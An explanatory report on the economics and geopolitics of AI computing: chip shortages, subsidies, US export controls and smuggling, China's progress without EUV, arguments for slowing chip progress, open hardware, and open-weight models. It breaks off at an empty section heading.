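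When chips are scarce, money alone may not be enough to get them. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* described such a shortage in May 2026. In November 2025, TSMC's chief executive had said that demand for its most advanced capacity was about three times what it could supply. By May, customers had booked TSMC's 2 nm lines through 2028 and had reserved all the capacity of a planned Arizona factory before construction began.

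Long contracts tie up much of the capacity for processors and memory, so a latecomer may be unable to buy any. TSMC also reserves capacity for customers with a long record of reliable orders, such as Apple, even when they pay less. It has reason to be cautious, because many chipmakers lost money after the pandemic when they expanded to meet orders that turned out to be inflated. TSMC and the main memory makers invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, and the industry can't make up for that quickly because new fabs take years to build.

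Even large companies can't always get enough manufacturing capacity. Nvidia and Broadcom reportedly asked TSMC for more and did not get it. Analysts cut their forecast of Google's 2026 AI chip production from four million chips to three million because packaging capacity was short. Still, a company that can commit billions of dollars years in advance has a much better chance of securing capacity than a start-up that doesn't know what it will need next year.

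TSMC may also have begun to ration chips according to its customers' finances. In November, TechSpot's *Wafer prices may climb up to 20% next year* (2026) relayed a report that TSMC sets a credit limit for each customer and wants cash for any part of an order above it. TSMC reportedly also considers how far each customer has got in building its data centres. The report is uncertain because it comes from a Chinese technology site that cites unnamed industry sources.

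If it is right, a start-up with a $200 million credit limit would have to pay $800 million in cash to order $1 billion of wafers, before it had any chips to use or sell. A company with a stronger balance sheet could place the same order at the same price without paying early.

Higher wafer prices could push out makers of cheap chips, too. Some Taiwanese design firms told customers they could not absorb the increases planned for 2027 and were prepared to drop certain products and use their share of the wafers for more profitable chips.

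The shortage affects small users mainly through rental prices. CNAS found that by May 2026, renting an H100 cost more than it had several years earlier, although newer chips had long since surpassed it. Figures for compute per dollar are usually based on the prices of new chips, so they may improve during a shortage even when a researcher who rents by the hour sees no improvement. A large company with a supply contract still benefits from each new generation of chips.

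This kind of shortage can end without any change in physics. TSMC's chief executive expected supply to meet demand in 2027, though the head of the memory maker SK Hynix thought the memory shortage could last until 2030. But slower technical progress makes shortages harder to end. Memory density has barely improved over the past decade, so memory makers have to build more fabs to increase their output. If processors stopped improving as well, any increase in the world's computing power would require more wafers, and TSMC would also have to build more fabs.

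### How far universities have fallen behind

Universities fell behind in AI while computing was getting cheaper. Their share of large-scale machine learning models dropped from about 65% in 2012 to 10% in 2023. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu et al., 2024) found that teams made up only of company employees trained about 81% of such models in 2022. One team outside industry used the supercomputers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, among the most powerful public machines in the United States, and still had less than 1% of the compute used for industry's largest model.

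Universities' lack of money is a key reason for the gap, but the way they organise research also matters. Doctoral students usually work alone or in small teams, while training a very large model takes many engineers. Besiroglu and colleagues also think the gap may be smaller in China, where state-backed laboratories such as the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence have given researchers unusually generous funding and compute.

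Academics can rent chips from cloud companies, but Pilz and colleagues note that renting more than a few thousand, even briefly, can be unaffordable. They worry that fewer outsiders will be able to check what companies claim about their models. Governments may also find it harder to follow what the most advanced systems can do.

Congress approved $30 million for the 2026 fiscal year for the National AI Research Resource, a US programme to give researchers computing power. That is about a thousandth of what Abilene cost. At Epoch AI's estimate of running costs, the $30 million would pay for roughly 4,400 H100-equivalents for a year, or 0.4% of Abilene's computing power. If compute per dollar keeps doubling every 2.5 years, $30 million will buy a computer as powerful as today's Abilene in about 25 years. CNAS wants Congress to increase the funding significantly, but ten times as much would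 still be about 1% of Abilene's cost.

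## How governments fund, own and restrict chipmaking and computing

The $30 million that Congress approved for academic computing is less than a thousandth of the $39 billion in grants it approved for chip factories in 2022. Governments have spent far more on chipmaking than on owning large AI computers, mainly because so few companies can make the chips. A country without a leading-edge fab depends on foreign suppliers, and a country with power over one of those suppliers can cut off a rival.

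### Why investors may not pay for a second supplier

TSMC's sales are running at about $187 billion a year. If a strong second foundry forced it to lower prices by 5%, its customers would save about $9 billion a year. Intel's foundry business is losing $7.6 billion a year at its latest quarterly rate, so TSMC's customers could together cover those losses and still come out ahead.

But a customer that buys a fifth of TSMC's output would save less than $2 billion, and it would get the lower prices whether or not it helped Intel. Each customer therefore has a reason to let the others pay. A government can solve this problem by collecting the money through taxes.

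The 5% is only an assumption, and TSMC is raising prices despite Intel's return. A second supplier is also valuable as insurance against a war or blockade around Taiwan. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in chip supply as the United States, which helps explain why China spends so heavily on its own industry.

### What the subsidies have bought

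| Programme | Money | Results |
|---|---|---|
| US CHIPS Act (2022) | $39 billion in grants for factories, plus tax credits | TSMC and Intel both make advanced chips in Arizona |
| Rapidus, Japan (founded 2022) | about ¥1.7 trillion ($11 billion) of state support by 2025 | working 2 nm test transistors in July 2025; target of mass production in 2027 |
| European Chips Act (2023) | €43 billion, public and private | no leading-edge foundry; Intel cancelled its planned German fabs in 2025 |
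| China's "Big Fund" (since 2014) | about 690 billion yuan ($95 billion) in three rounds | 7 nm-class chips made without EUV |

The American grants cover only a small part of the cost of a fab. TSMC's award of up to $6.6 billion was about 10% of the $65 billion it then planned to spend in Phoenix. The tax credit can be worth more. In 2025 Congress raised it from 25% to 35% of qualifying investment, so on a $20 billion fab it could reach $7 billion.

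In August 2025 the US government agreed to take about 10% of Intel for $8.9 billion, using grants it had already awarded to Intel but not yet paid out. The government has no seat on the board, but it can buy another 5% cheaply if Intel gives up majority ownership of its foundry business. That makes it harder for Intel to sell the factories, even if shareholders would profit from a sale. It is unclear whether the government's stake helped Intel win the first outside customer for its 18A manufacturing process.

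Rapidus is the clearest case of a state paying for something that investors would not. Its eight founding shareholders, which include Toyota and Sony, put in only ¥7.3 billion, less than a hundredth of what the government later committed. Rapidus licensed its 2 nm technology from IBM. A test transistor shows that the process can work, but a foundry needs high yields and large orders to make money, and both depend on experience that Rapidus doesn't have.

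Europe wanted to double its share of world chip production to 20% by 2030, but in 2025 the European Court of Auditors cited a forecast of 11.7%. The main new foundry under construction, a TSMC joint venture in Dresden with €5 billion of German aid, will make older types of chips for cars and industry, not AI chips.

A government could also build its own fab. In a 2003 paper quoted in *Slowing Moore's Law*, the US senator Joseph Lieberman rejected this option for military chips because he expected such a fab to fall behind after a generation or two, cut off from the commercial industry's advances and savings. The CHIPS Act and the Intel stake follow the same reasoning, since in both the government pays part of the cost and a company runs the factory.

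### Public AI computers

Governments own large computers too, but few are nearly as powerful as the largest company systems. JUPITER, which opened in Germany in 2025 as Europe's fastest supercomputer, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation. That gives it roughly 2% of the AI computing power of Stargate Abilene.

Comparing machines this way somewhat understates the usefulness of public ones. AI comparisons use 8-bit arithmetic, but national laboratories run climate models, materials research and nuclear weapons simulations, which often need 64-bit numbers. Even so, a government that wanted to train a frontier model would have too few chips.

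Newer plans are larger. The European Union wants up to five AI "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each, roughly a quarter of the number at Abilene. In October 2025, the US Department of Energy announced Solstice, a machine similar in size to one gigafactory. Even this public computer relies on the department's partners, Nvidia and Oracle, for much of the work.

### Export controls since 2022

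The United States can restrict chips made abroad because nearly every advanced fab uses American machines or software. Under US law, a foreign company that uses them may need an American licence to sell certain products to China. According to the American Action Forum, a Washington think tank, the US government has also worked with the Netherlands and Japan, which make much of the other essential equipment.

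| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The US restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China |
| October 2023 | It tightens the rules and covers more chips |
| December 2024 | It restricts high-bandwidth memory (HBM) |
| April 2025 | It requires a licence for the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia designed to comply with the earlier rules |
| July 2025 | It allows the H20 again, and China then restricts purchases |
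| December 2025 to January 2026 | It opens a way to sell China the H200, which is several times faster than the H20 |

The US reversed much of its earlier policy when it approved the H200 for China, the latest change to its controls. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, called the H200 the most powerful AI chip the US had ever approved for China. The Institute for Security and Technology noted in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) that Congress was meanwhile showing more interest in limiting China's remote access to chips, and concluded that Washington was sending mixed signals about its goal.

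China's regulators banned purchases of Nvidia's H20, ostensibly to promote domestic chips, according to the Institute for Progress, a US think tank. H200 shipments also stalled in 2026 pending regulatory decisions. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026) relayed a report that Huawei expected $12 billion of AI chip revenue for the year, up from $7.5 billion. US export controls and China's response have given Huawei a protected market, although its yearly AI chip revenue is about a ninth of Nvidia's quarterly data-centre revenue.

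### How many chips smugglers bring in

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates chip smuggling in two ways. The first starts with indictments and news reports about chips that left legal supply chains, then adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases. The second multiplies the number of sellers in China's grey market by the number of chips each sells.

| Method | Central estimate to end of 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% confidence interval |
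|---|---|---|
| Chips diverted from legal channels | 530,000 | 180,000–1.6 million |
| Chips resold in China | 700,000 | 230,000–2.3 million |
| Both combined | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |

Known allegations of chip smuggling to China add up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, about half of them from a single case involving employees of the server maker Supermicro. The largest unknown is how much smuggling goes undetected. If 150,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents reached China, the total smuggled would be about 190,000 if investigators detect 80% of smuggling, and 1.5 million if they detect 10%. Epoch AI's central guess is that they detect 25%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

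The combined interval is narrower than either estimate's own interval because Epoch AI averaged the two estimates. The narrower interval is justified only if their errors are mostly independent. But the estimates share several cases, and both depend heavily on what journalists happened to find, so the true uncertainty is probably greater.

China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling through Malaysia but doesn't prove it. C4ADS (2026), a US group that investigates illicit networks, found in September that restricted Nvidia chips were still reaching China through universities and South-East Asian middlemen.

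Smuggling has weakened the export controls but not defeated them. The central estimate is that smuggled chips provide about a third of China's AI compute but only 3% of the world's, which is less than the Abilene data center alone provides. Smuggled chips can cost 1.5 to 2 times the normal price. At the usual rate of improvement in compute per dollar, a buyer paying that much gets what an ordinary buyer got for the same money 1.5 to 2.5 years earlier.

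Chinese companies can also get access to restricted chips legally. In April 2026 they could generally still rent them in data centres outside China, though the American Action Forum says the export controls have begun to cover such cloud services. If enforcement on rented chips stays weak, Chinese developers will have more compute than the chips in China provide.

### How far China has got without EUV

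China is the best test of whether a state can reach leading-edge chipmaking by spending money. It has spent more than any other government in the table above and has a huge home market, but it can't buy EUV machines.

China's most advanced chips come from SMIC. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) found from a teardown of a Huawei phone that SMIC had made the phone's processor with N+3, an improved 7 nm-class process that doesn't use EUV. According to a SemiAnalysis teardown reported by Tom's Hardware, N+3 holds about 113 million transistors per square millimetre, slightly more than TSMC's 6 nm process, which does use EUV. That density falls between those of the 7 nm and 5 nm nodes that TSMC introduced in 2018 and 2020, so SMIC reached it between five and seven years after TSMC.

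Epoch AI estimates that the TSMC process for Nvidia's next chips fits 224 million transistors per square millimetre, twice SMIC's density, and expects the ratio to stay about the same until 2030. SMIC's next process, N+4, should increase its density by only about 20%.

Doing without EUV is also expensive, because SMIC has to expose the finest layers several times. TrendForce's *SMIC Reported to Complete 5nm Chips by 2025* (2025) reported industry claims that SMIC's 5 nm-class wafers cost up to 50% more than TSMC's and that its yield was only a third as high. Together, these figures would make each working chip up to 4.5 times as expensive as TSMC's (1.5 ÷ ⅓). The claims are second-hand, and SMIC may have improved since March 2025, when they were made.

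Huawei's designs suggest that yield is still a problem. Its 2025 AI chip used two pieces of silicon of about 665 square millimetres each, many of them reportedly made by TSMC. For its 2026 chip, the Ascend 950, which depends more on SMIC, Huawei cut them to about 400. If defects fall at random and 30% of the larger pieces work, the share rises to

0.30^(400/665) ≈ 48%

for the smaller ones. Huawei gets more working silicon from each wafer but less computing power in each chip.

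### China's output of AI chips

China reportedly wants to raise its output of advanced chips from fewer than 20,000 wafers to 100,000 within one or two years (TrendForce, *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years*, 2026). Demand far exceeds supply. Liang and Li see SMIC's capacity as a more immediate limit than the ability to design chips (*China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, 2026).

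Epoch AI thinks the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limits Huawei even more. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before the restrictions of December 2024, but Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. Huawei is likely to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, half of them with slower memory in place of HBM. Both limits can apply at once, because the chips without HBM still need processor silicon from SMIC.

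Those 1.5 million chips amount to about 880,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 23 million from Nvidia. Huawei's entire output for the year would not fill one Abilene. With only Chinese HBM, it would make far less. Epoch AI divides the resulting gap into two factors:

Nvidia's lead in compute = its lead in usable HBM × its lead in compute per gigabyte

In 2026 this is 73 × 2.7, or about 200, and in 2028 it is 11 × 9, or about 100. The first factor falls because China's memory makers are expanding quickly, but the second rises because Nvidia's chips will do much more with each gigabyte by then. Even if China's memory production grew 18-fold by the end of 2030, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei would make 12–18% as much compute that year as Nvidia will in 2028.

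The gap is smaller by other measures. Epoch AI guesses that the better version of the Ascend 950 sells for about $20,000. At that price, it does less than a third as much arithmetic per dollar as Nvidia's B300 but moves about as much data per dollar, which matters because many AI systems spend much of their time waiting for data. Huawei also wires far more chips together than Nvidia does and plans groups of 8,192.

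Large groups of weak chips use more electricity for the same computation, though. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of about 81,000 H100s and 170 megawatts of power for its computing equipment, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. That is 8% of Abilene's computing power for 21% of its electricity, or 2.6 times as much electricity per unit of computation. Software is another weakness. When the Chinese AI company DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's chips, it could not complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia.

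### China's own lithography machines

China has started to make immersion scanners, the older machines that SMIC uses for multiple exposures. James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, puts production at about five a year, compared with ASML's 130. Chinese fabs still rely on foreign scanners, and ASML made roughly 16% of its sales in China in the first half of 2026, according to a report carried by Euronext. These fabs can keep expanding as long as the Dutch government lets them buy ASML's immersion scanners. Dutch controls already restrict some of them, according to The Standard's *China starts production of home grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools*.

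In December 2025 Reuters reported that a secret project in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine. According to StratNews Global, the machine used parts from older ASML machines bought second-hand, and Huawei was coordinating the companies and institutes involved. The government wants working chips from the prototype by 2028, but people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic (TechSpot's *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*).

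In October 2026 a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, showed a prototype EUV light source that it said was 90% Chinese-made and would be ready for sale in three to five years. Jo (2026) reports in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* that the light source falls far short of what a factory needs, and that experts doubt China can build a viable EUV machine within a decade. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University in Seoul, suspects that such announcements are meant to persuade Washington that its restrictions are pointless. China announced a less advanced scanner years ago, but Ahn has yet to hear of a factory using it for mass production.

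China could plausibly make a few EUV chips by 2030, but building enough good machines to run a large fab would probably take several years more. The sceptics may be too pessimistic, because copying an existing machine is easier than inventing one. Still, ASML took about 18 years to go from its first working EUV prototype, in 2001, to the first commercial chips in 2019, and a light source is only one part of the machine.

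State money has nevertheless given China an industry that can survive under restrictions. *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that SMIC's revenue reached a record $3.19 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and its profit more than doubled. About 91% of its sales were in China. TSMC's revenue was nearly 15 times SMIC's. China now has a secure supply of chips several years behind the best, which is valuable to a government that fears being cut off.

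### Could governments slow chip progress on purpose?

Gwern Branwen wrote *Slowing Moore's Law* in 2012, a decade before the main controls on China, and has updated it since. Branwen was interested in a different danger, that people might copy a human brain into software and the result might be untrustworthy. Because such a copy would need enormous computing power, Branwen asked whether governments could delay it by regulating fabs.

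Branwen argues that chipmaking is centralised because a small fab can't spread its fixed costs over enough chips or build up the experience of a large one, so regulation is unlikely to drive production into many small fabs beyond the regulators' reach. Even if it did, chips would become more expensive and progress would slow, as the regulators intended.

Secret fabs are unlikely for similar reasons. Illegal drug makers can hide because they need little equipment and mostly use processes more than a century old, but a fab can need 60 megawatts of electricity and miles of pipes for ultrapure water.

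Events since 2012 support the claim about centralisation. The number of leading-edge makers has fallen further, and the export controls have not led to any small, independent leading-edge fabs. China responded to the controls by backing large companies and a huge state project. But the controls also exposed a weakness in the idea, because a government that can easily watch a fab may still lose track of the chips once they leave it. A single server holding eight chips is easy to ship through a third country.

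Branwen considered it very unlikely that China would agree to limit chip progress. Its government depends on economic growth, large chip companies would lobby against limits, and Chinese leaders tend to see international agreements as tools of a system biased against them. They could also argue that China is entitled to develop as the West did. The economic objections also apply to the United States, Taiwan and South Korea, which all earn a great deal from advanced chips. Branwen acknowledged that slower progress would raise the price of computing for poor countries and reduce economic growth.

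In the essay, Branwen responded with the example of nuclear weapons. Only nine countries have them today, although many people after 1945 thought their spread was inevitable. Several other countries gave up their weapons or programmes. Countries that developed them later mostly built crude bombs, because advanced designs depend on practical knowledge that is hard to pass on. Branwen concluded that governments can control the most advanced forms of a technology much more easily than its older ones.

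This matches what has happened with chips so far, since China can make 7 nm-class chips but not 2 nm ones. But it is a weak argument for restraint by the leaders. Non-proliferation mainly stopped other countries from getting nuclear weapons, while the United States and the Soviet Union built tens of thousands. The export controls likewise hold back China and leave TSMC and Nvidia free to advance. Chips are also far more useful to ordinary businesses than warheads, so countries would lose much more by giving up better ones.

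An agreement might still work for a while without China. TSMC, Samsung, Intel and ASML are all in the United States or countries friendly with it. If they stopped at today's densities, SMIC would need almost four steps of 20% to catch up with the process for Nvidia's next chips, and each step is harder without EUV. The larger obstacle is that none of these governments has shown any wish to stop its own companies. The computer scientist Anthony Berglas, who proposed a similar ban on faster chips, later decided that restricting hardware would not work.

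### Are frontier computers moving to states?

So far, ownership has shifted toward companies, which now own most AI supercomputing power. The four programmes in the subsidy table total roughly $200 billion over more than fifteen years, including some private money. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent more than that in the third quarter of 2026 alone. TSMC's capital spending this year exceeds all the factory grants in the CHIPS Act.

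The comparison leaves out tax credits and support from local governments, so it understates public spending. According to King's College London, China also has a newer National Venture Capital Guidance Fund of about $138 billion, though it covers AI and quantum computing as well as chips. The same source puts private investment in the United States at about 12 times China's. None of this changes the comparison's overall conclusion.

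States have gained influence mainly by steering companies. According to Epoch AI's customs-based estimates, 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The US government owns little of that 72%, but it can decide where companies may sell chips and, increasingly, who may use the software that runs on them. According to the American Action Forum, it restricted foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models in 2026. China also tells its companies which foreign chips not to buy. Even the Horinger data centre belongs to Huawei rather than to the state.

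To build advanced chips, Japan has to keep paying for Rapidus until customers arrive, and China has to pay for fabs, memory and lithography at the same time. The United States can restrict other countries' chipmaking by enforcing a licence rule at a tiny fraction of that cost, but only while the rest of the world depends on its technology. If cheap scaling ended and the most advanced chips stopped improving, that dependence would slowly weaken as others caught up.

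## Why a slowdown could instead help smaller builders

If the most advanced chips stopped improving, chip buyers and designers would gain along with TSMC's rivals. A foundry that reached the last node years late would still make chips as good as anyone's, so buyers could choose between several equal suppliers. The foundries would finish paying for their machines, and Jones estimates that a wafer then costs less than half as much to make. Competition would push prices towards the cost of running the fabs. Owners could keep a computer until it wore out, and designers could go on improving and selling the same chip for years.

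If competition removed all of Nvidia's profit, a B200 would be about five times cheaper, equal to about six years of progress at the usual rate. On Epoch AI's figures, using computing equipment for seven years instead of three would also nearly halve the yearly cost of a large data centre. But each of these savings can happen only once, and after that computing would get cheaper only if something other than the transistor improved.

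### Huang's case for open hardware

In *Moore's Law is Dying (and that could be good)*, a 2015 article in IEEE Spectrum, the hardware designer Andrew "bunnie" Huang argued that a slowdown would favour open hardware, whose makers publish enough documentation for others to copy, change and sell their designs. He said such companies were rare because electronics improved so quickly, which favoured large companies with closed designs.

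Huang had worked out the argument four years earlier in *Why the Best Days of Open Hardware are Yet to Come* (2011), on the blog bunniestudios. Suppose a small company improves a device each year by 75% of its original performance. Its competitors do nothing except buy newer chips, which double in performance every T years. After t years the small company is still ahead if

1 + 0.75t > 2^(t/T)

When chips doubled every 18 months, the small company was never more than 11% ahead and its competitors overtook it within two years, so it was better to "sit and wait". If chips double every three years, its lead peaks at 63% and lasts almost nine years. The table applies the formula to Huang's two scenarios and to recent rates of progress.

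| What improves | Doubling time | How long the small company stays ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in Huang's account of the past | 1.5 years | just under 2 years |
| Chips in Huang's slow scenario | 3 years | almost 9 years |
| Transistor density at TSMC, 5 nm to 2 nm | 6 years | 26 years |
| AI compute per dollar, long run | 2.5 years | 6 years |
| AI compute per dollar, 2023–2025 | 1.7 years | under 3 years |

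Fast progress also favored large companies. A company had to develop three or four generations of a product at once and sell each one before it became outdated. A company selling 10,000 units a month would need eight years to reach a million buyers. Keeping a design secret delayed imitators by a few months, which mattered when a generation lasted only 18 months. With slower progress, Huang expected standard parts that fit many devices, a return of repair shops, and "heirloom laptops" that parents hand down to their children.

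Huang's examples came from markets where buyers cared little about speed. The Arduino, a simple circuit board for hobbyists and teachers, had used nearly the same hardware since 2005, which gave its users time to build a large community around it. Small Chinese workshops, known as Shanzhai, shared blueprints for basic mobile phones and produced many inventive variations on the same chips.

The result depends heavily on the 75%. A company that adds only 25% a year loses its lead within a year even if chips double every three years. The formula also assumes that nobody else improves the design. Metro (2015), a reader commenting on *The Death of Moore's Law Will Spur Innovation*, objected that organisations with deep pockets would "seek to redefine the problem". This happened in AI. Transistor density now rises more slowly than in Huang's slow scenario, but Nvidia and its rivals kept compute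 per dollar growing by using numbers with fewer bits and specialised circuits. A small company that designs an AI chip therefore has a few years, rather than a few decades, to profit from it.

### What open chips have achieved

To design a chip, engineers need the foundry's process design kit, the files that describe what its production line can make. Foundries usually keep these kits secret. While at Google, Tim Ansell led the release of the first open kit, for a 130 nm process at the American foundry SkyWater (Ansell, 2026, *wafer.space*). Free software now covers the rest of the design work.

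Sharing wafers made chip production affordable. A SkyWater run costs $200,000 to $300,000, according to Metacast's *Building wafer.space with Tim Ansell*, and the company Efabless used to divide each run among 40 designs. Tiny Tapeout, a programme that splits the space further, charges around $300 a design and has handled almost 3,000 projects. Ansell's company, wafer.space, sells 1,000 chips made with a 180 nm process for $2,000 to $8,000, depending on their size, according to Crowd Supply.

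Universities, companies and hobbyists have used these services to make working chips, including a processor that can run Linux. One open design, SlugTPU, is a small AI chip with an 8-by-8 grid of multipliers. It can do 64 multiplications at a time, compared with 3,584 calculations for Nvidia's P100 in 2016.

The supply of cheap chips is fragile. Efabless was the main way to make small numbers of open chips until it shut down in early 2025, according to Tiny Tapeout's *Wafer.space*. Tiny Tapeout warned its users that ChipFoundry, which succeeded Efabless on the SkyWater process, goes ahead with a run only if customers fill at least half of the places.

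Huang's own latest chip, the Baochip-1x, is a more demanding test. It is a small processor for security devices, made by TSMC at 22 nm. Huang has published the design of every part that computes on data, but some supporting parts, such as the USB circuitry and voltage regulators, remain closed. In bunniestudios' *Baochip-1x*, Huang explains how someone without investors could afford to make it. A company called Crossbar was already paying for a security chip with some unused space. Huang advised Crossbar in return for permission to put open processor cores in that space and sell a version under a separate brand. The main expense was memory and connections, which both versions share, and the added cores take up only a few percent of the area.

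The project is small. Its crowdfunding campaign raised $37,038, according to Crowd Supply's *Dabao Evaluation Board for Baochip-1x*, and the first boards left the factory in June 2026. Huang thinks it could take more than a decade before fully open chips can compete on price. Some obstacles are unrelated to Moore's law. For example, security certifiers can give an open design a lower score because attackers can read it too.

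So Huang was right about simple chips on old processes. EEJournal (2015) similarly argued for stable older nodes, where yields are high and one-off design costs are lower. But 180 nm production would probably have become cheap with age even if the newest processes had kept improving at their old pace, so these chips are only weak evidence that the slowdown helped. And no one has made an open chip that can compete with Nvidia's.

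### Three ways scaling could go

Huang describes a future in which transistors eventually stop shrinking, while those who fear concentration describe one in which transistors keep shrinking but each node costs more. Transistors could also shrink slowly while other parts of the computer improve.

| What happens | Who could make the best chips | Who could own large computers |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinking stops | More foundries, as followers reach the last node, but only those that can pay for a fab | The richest own the largest, but others can keep adding to machines that don't become outdated |
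| Shrinking continues at rising cost | One to three companies | Mainly companies and states that can pay for each new generation |
| Shrinking slows while other improvements continue | Probably today's three makers, serving many designers | The biggest spenders first, then others as compute gets cheaper |

The concentration argument holds only if shrinking continues at rising cost. If shrinking stopped, TSMC's followers could soon make everything it sells. If other improvements kept making computing cheaper, anyone could soon afford today's level of computing, even if the newest node were expensive. Even rich buyers stay on the old node when the new one isn't good enough to justify its price, as Nvidia and AMD did when they skipped 20 nm.

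Huang's argument holds fully only if transistors stop shrinking and no other way of improving chips takes over. Otherwise, the paid-off fab makes outdated chips, and a designer who keeps the same product for ten years loses customers to better products.

Even if hardware scaling stopped completely, the ability to make chips would spread more than the ability to build the largest computers. Stargate Abilene cost about $31,000 per H100-equivalent. At that price, a public programme with $30 million a year could add about 1,000 H100-equivalents annually. After ten years it would have 10,000, if none wore out, or 1% of Abilene. If the whole system became five times cheaper, the programme would have 5%, which would be valuable to researchers but still well short of the frontier.

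For AI computing, the evidence best fits a slowdown in transistor shrinking while other improvements continue. Density is rising slowly, but compute per dollar is still growing quickly. Leading-edge manufacturing looks more like a case of transistors shrinking at rising cost, but silicon makes up so little of an AI chip's price that computing has still become cheaper. TSMC still plans denser transistors, so there is no sign yet of a complete stop.

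Builders without frontier hardware therefore can't count on a halt to let them catch up. They have three other ways to take part, which already work to different degrees.

### Needing less compute

Better algorithms can replace hardware. One widely used method is the mixture of experts, which divides much of a model into separate "experts" and uses only a few of them for each token, or fragment of text. Training then takes roughly

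operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

where the active parameters are those the model uses for one token.

Marin, an open laboratory that began at Stanford University, is using this method for a model with 535 billion parameters, of which 23 billion are active. With 18 trillion tokens, the formula gives 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, close to the 2.7 × 10²⁴ reported in Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026). Using all the parameters for every token would take 23 times as many operations, though it would probably also produce a better model.

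*Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) gives a fairer measure of the saving. On an earlier model, Marin's mixture of experts was in theory 6.7 times as efficient as the laboratory's previous method, which used every parameter. Training was 3.6 times as fast in practice, because real chips ran the new design less efficiently. At the usual rate, compute per dollar takes more than four years to improve that much.

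Small trial runs also save compute. Before the main run, Marin trained four smaller models using about 1% of the main run's compute, according to Huxiu. The team found a numerical problem that could have ruined the large model and fixed it before training that model. A laboratory that can afford only one large run gains a lot from catching such a problem early.

The main objection is that the best-funded developers can use the same algorithms. Meta, for example, used a mixture of experts for its Llama 4 Behemoth, which had 288 billion active parameters. xAI's Grok 4 took about 185 times as much compute to train as Marin's plan requires. If both developers became 3.6 times as efficient, that ratio would stay the same. A published method narrows the gap only when the large companies already had it or can't use it as effectively. They also keep some methods secret, so small laboratories have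 to rediscover them.

Better algorithms still help a hospital or university that needs a model good enough for a particular task, however capable the leading developers' models are by then.

### Using someone else's training run

A builder can also skip the expensive training and download an open-weight model. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how far these models trail proprietary ones, using an index that scores old and new models on a common scale. For each open-weight model, Raschka looked for the first day a publicly available proprietary model reached the same score.

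On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag at release has followed no clear trend. It was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

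Other measures give longer lags. Epoch AI's index shows an average lag of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier comparison across 17 benchmarks, found a gap of 4–6 months on public tests but 8–10 months on private ones. Developers can train for public tests, deliberately or not, so the private results are probably the better guide to new tasks. The choice of test can matter even more. Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind in Raschka's comparison, but by SemiAnalysis's measure it was the first open model to catch up with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI had released more than a year earlier.

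Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the lag behind what the leading companies use internally could be longer than any of these figures.

Even with a lag of a few months, small builders can still use very capable AI. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Moonshot's launch price for the model was $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, half the price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Once the weights are public, other companies with suitable hardware can offer the same model, and competition between them can push the price down further. Most users will need such a company because large models take up so much memory. Amazon Ergo's 1.1 trillion parameters, for example, take up 550 gigabytes even at 4 bits each, which would fill the memory of about seven H100s.

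If progress at the frontier slowed, the same delay would leave smaller builders fewer points behind. The leading score rose from 337 to 368 in at most 93 days. If the same gain took a year, a model three months behind would trail by about 8 points instead of 31.

But someone has to pay to train open models. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) says their future depends more on economics than on ability, because investment depends on revenue. A company that gives away its weights lets others compete with it to serve the model. If progress became more expensive, fewer companies might be willing to release their weights. Models already released would remain available but slowly fall behind.

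Marin relies on donations, so it doesn't need revenue. The foundation of Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Lori Huang donated the computing power for its current run, according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026). The run uses 11 racks of 72 chips each for about three months. At Epoch AI's estimate of costs at Abilene, this would cost about $3.5 million, excluding staff, earlier experiments and any profit for the owner. Many governments and large universities could afford that, so Marin need not always depend on the head of a chip company.

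Smaller builders could also use public computers. *Training a 1T-Parameter MoE on EU public infrastructure with PyTorch and TorchTitan* (Simpson, 2026) describes training a model of about a trillion parameters on shared European machines, which engineers had thought impossible in practice. Europe's public machines are small compared with Abilene, but a state that pays for training can release the weights without having to recover the cost.

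### Pooling scattered machines

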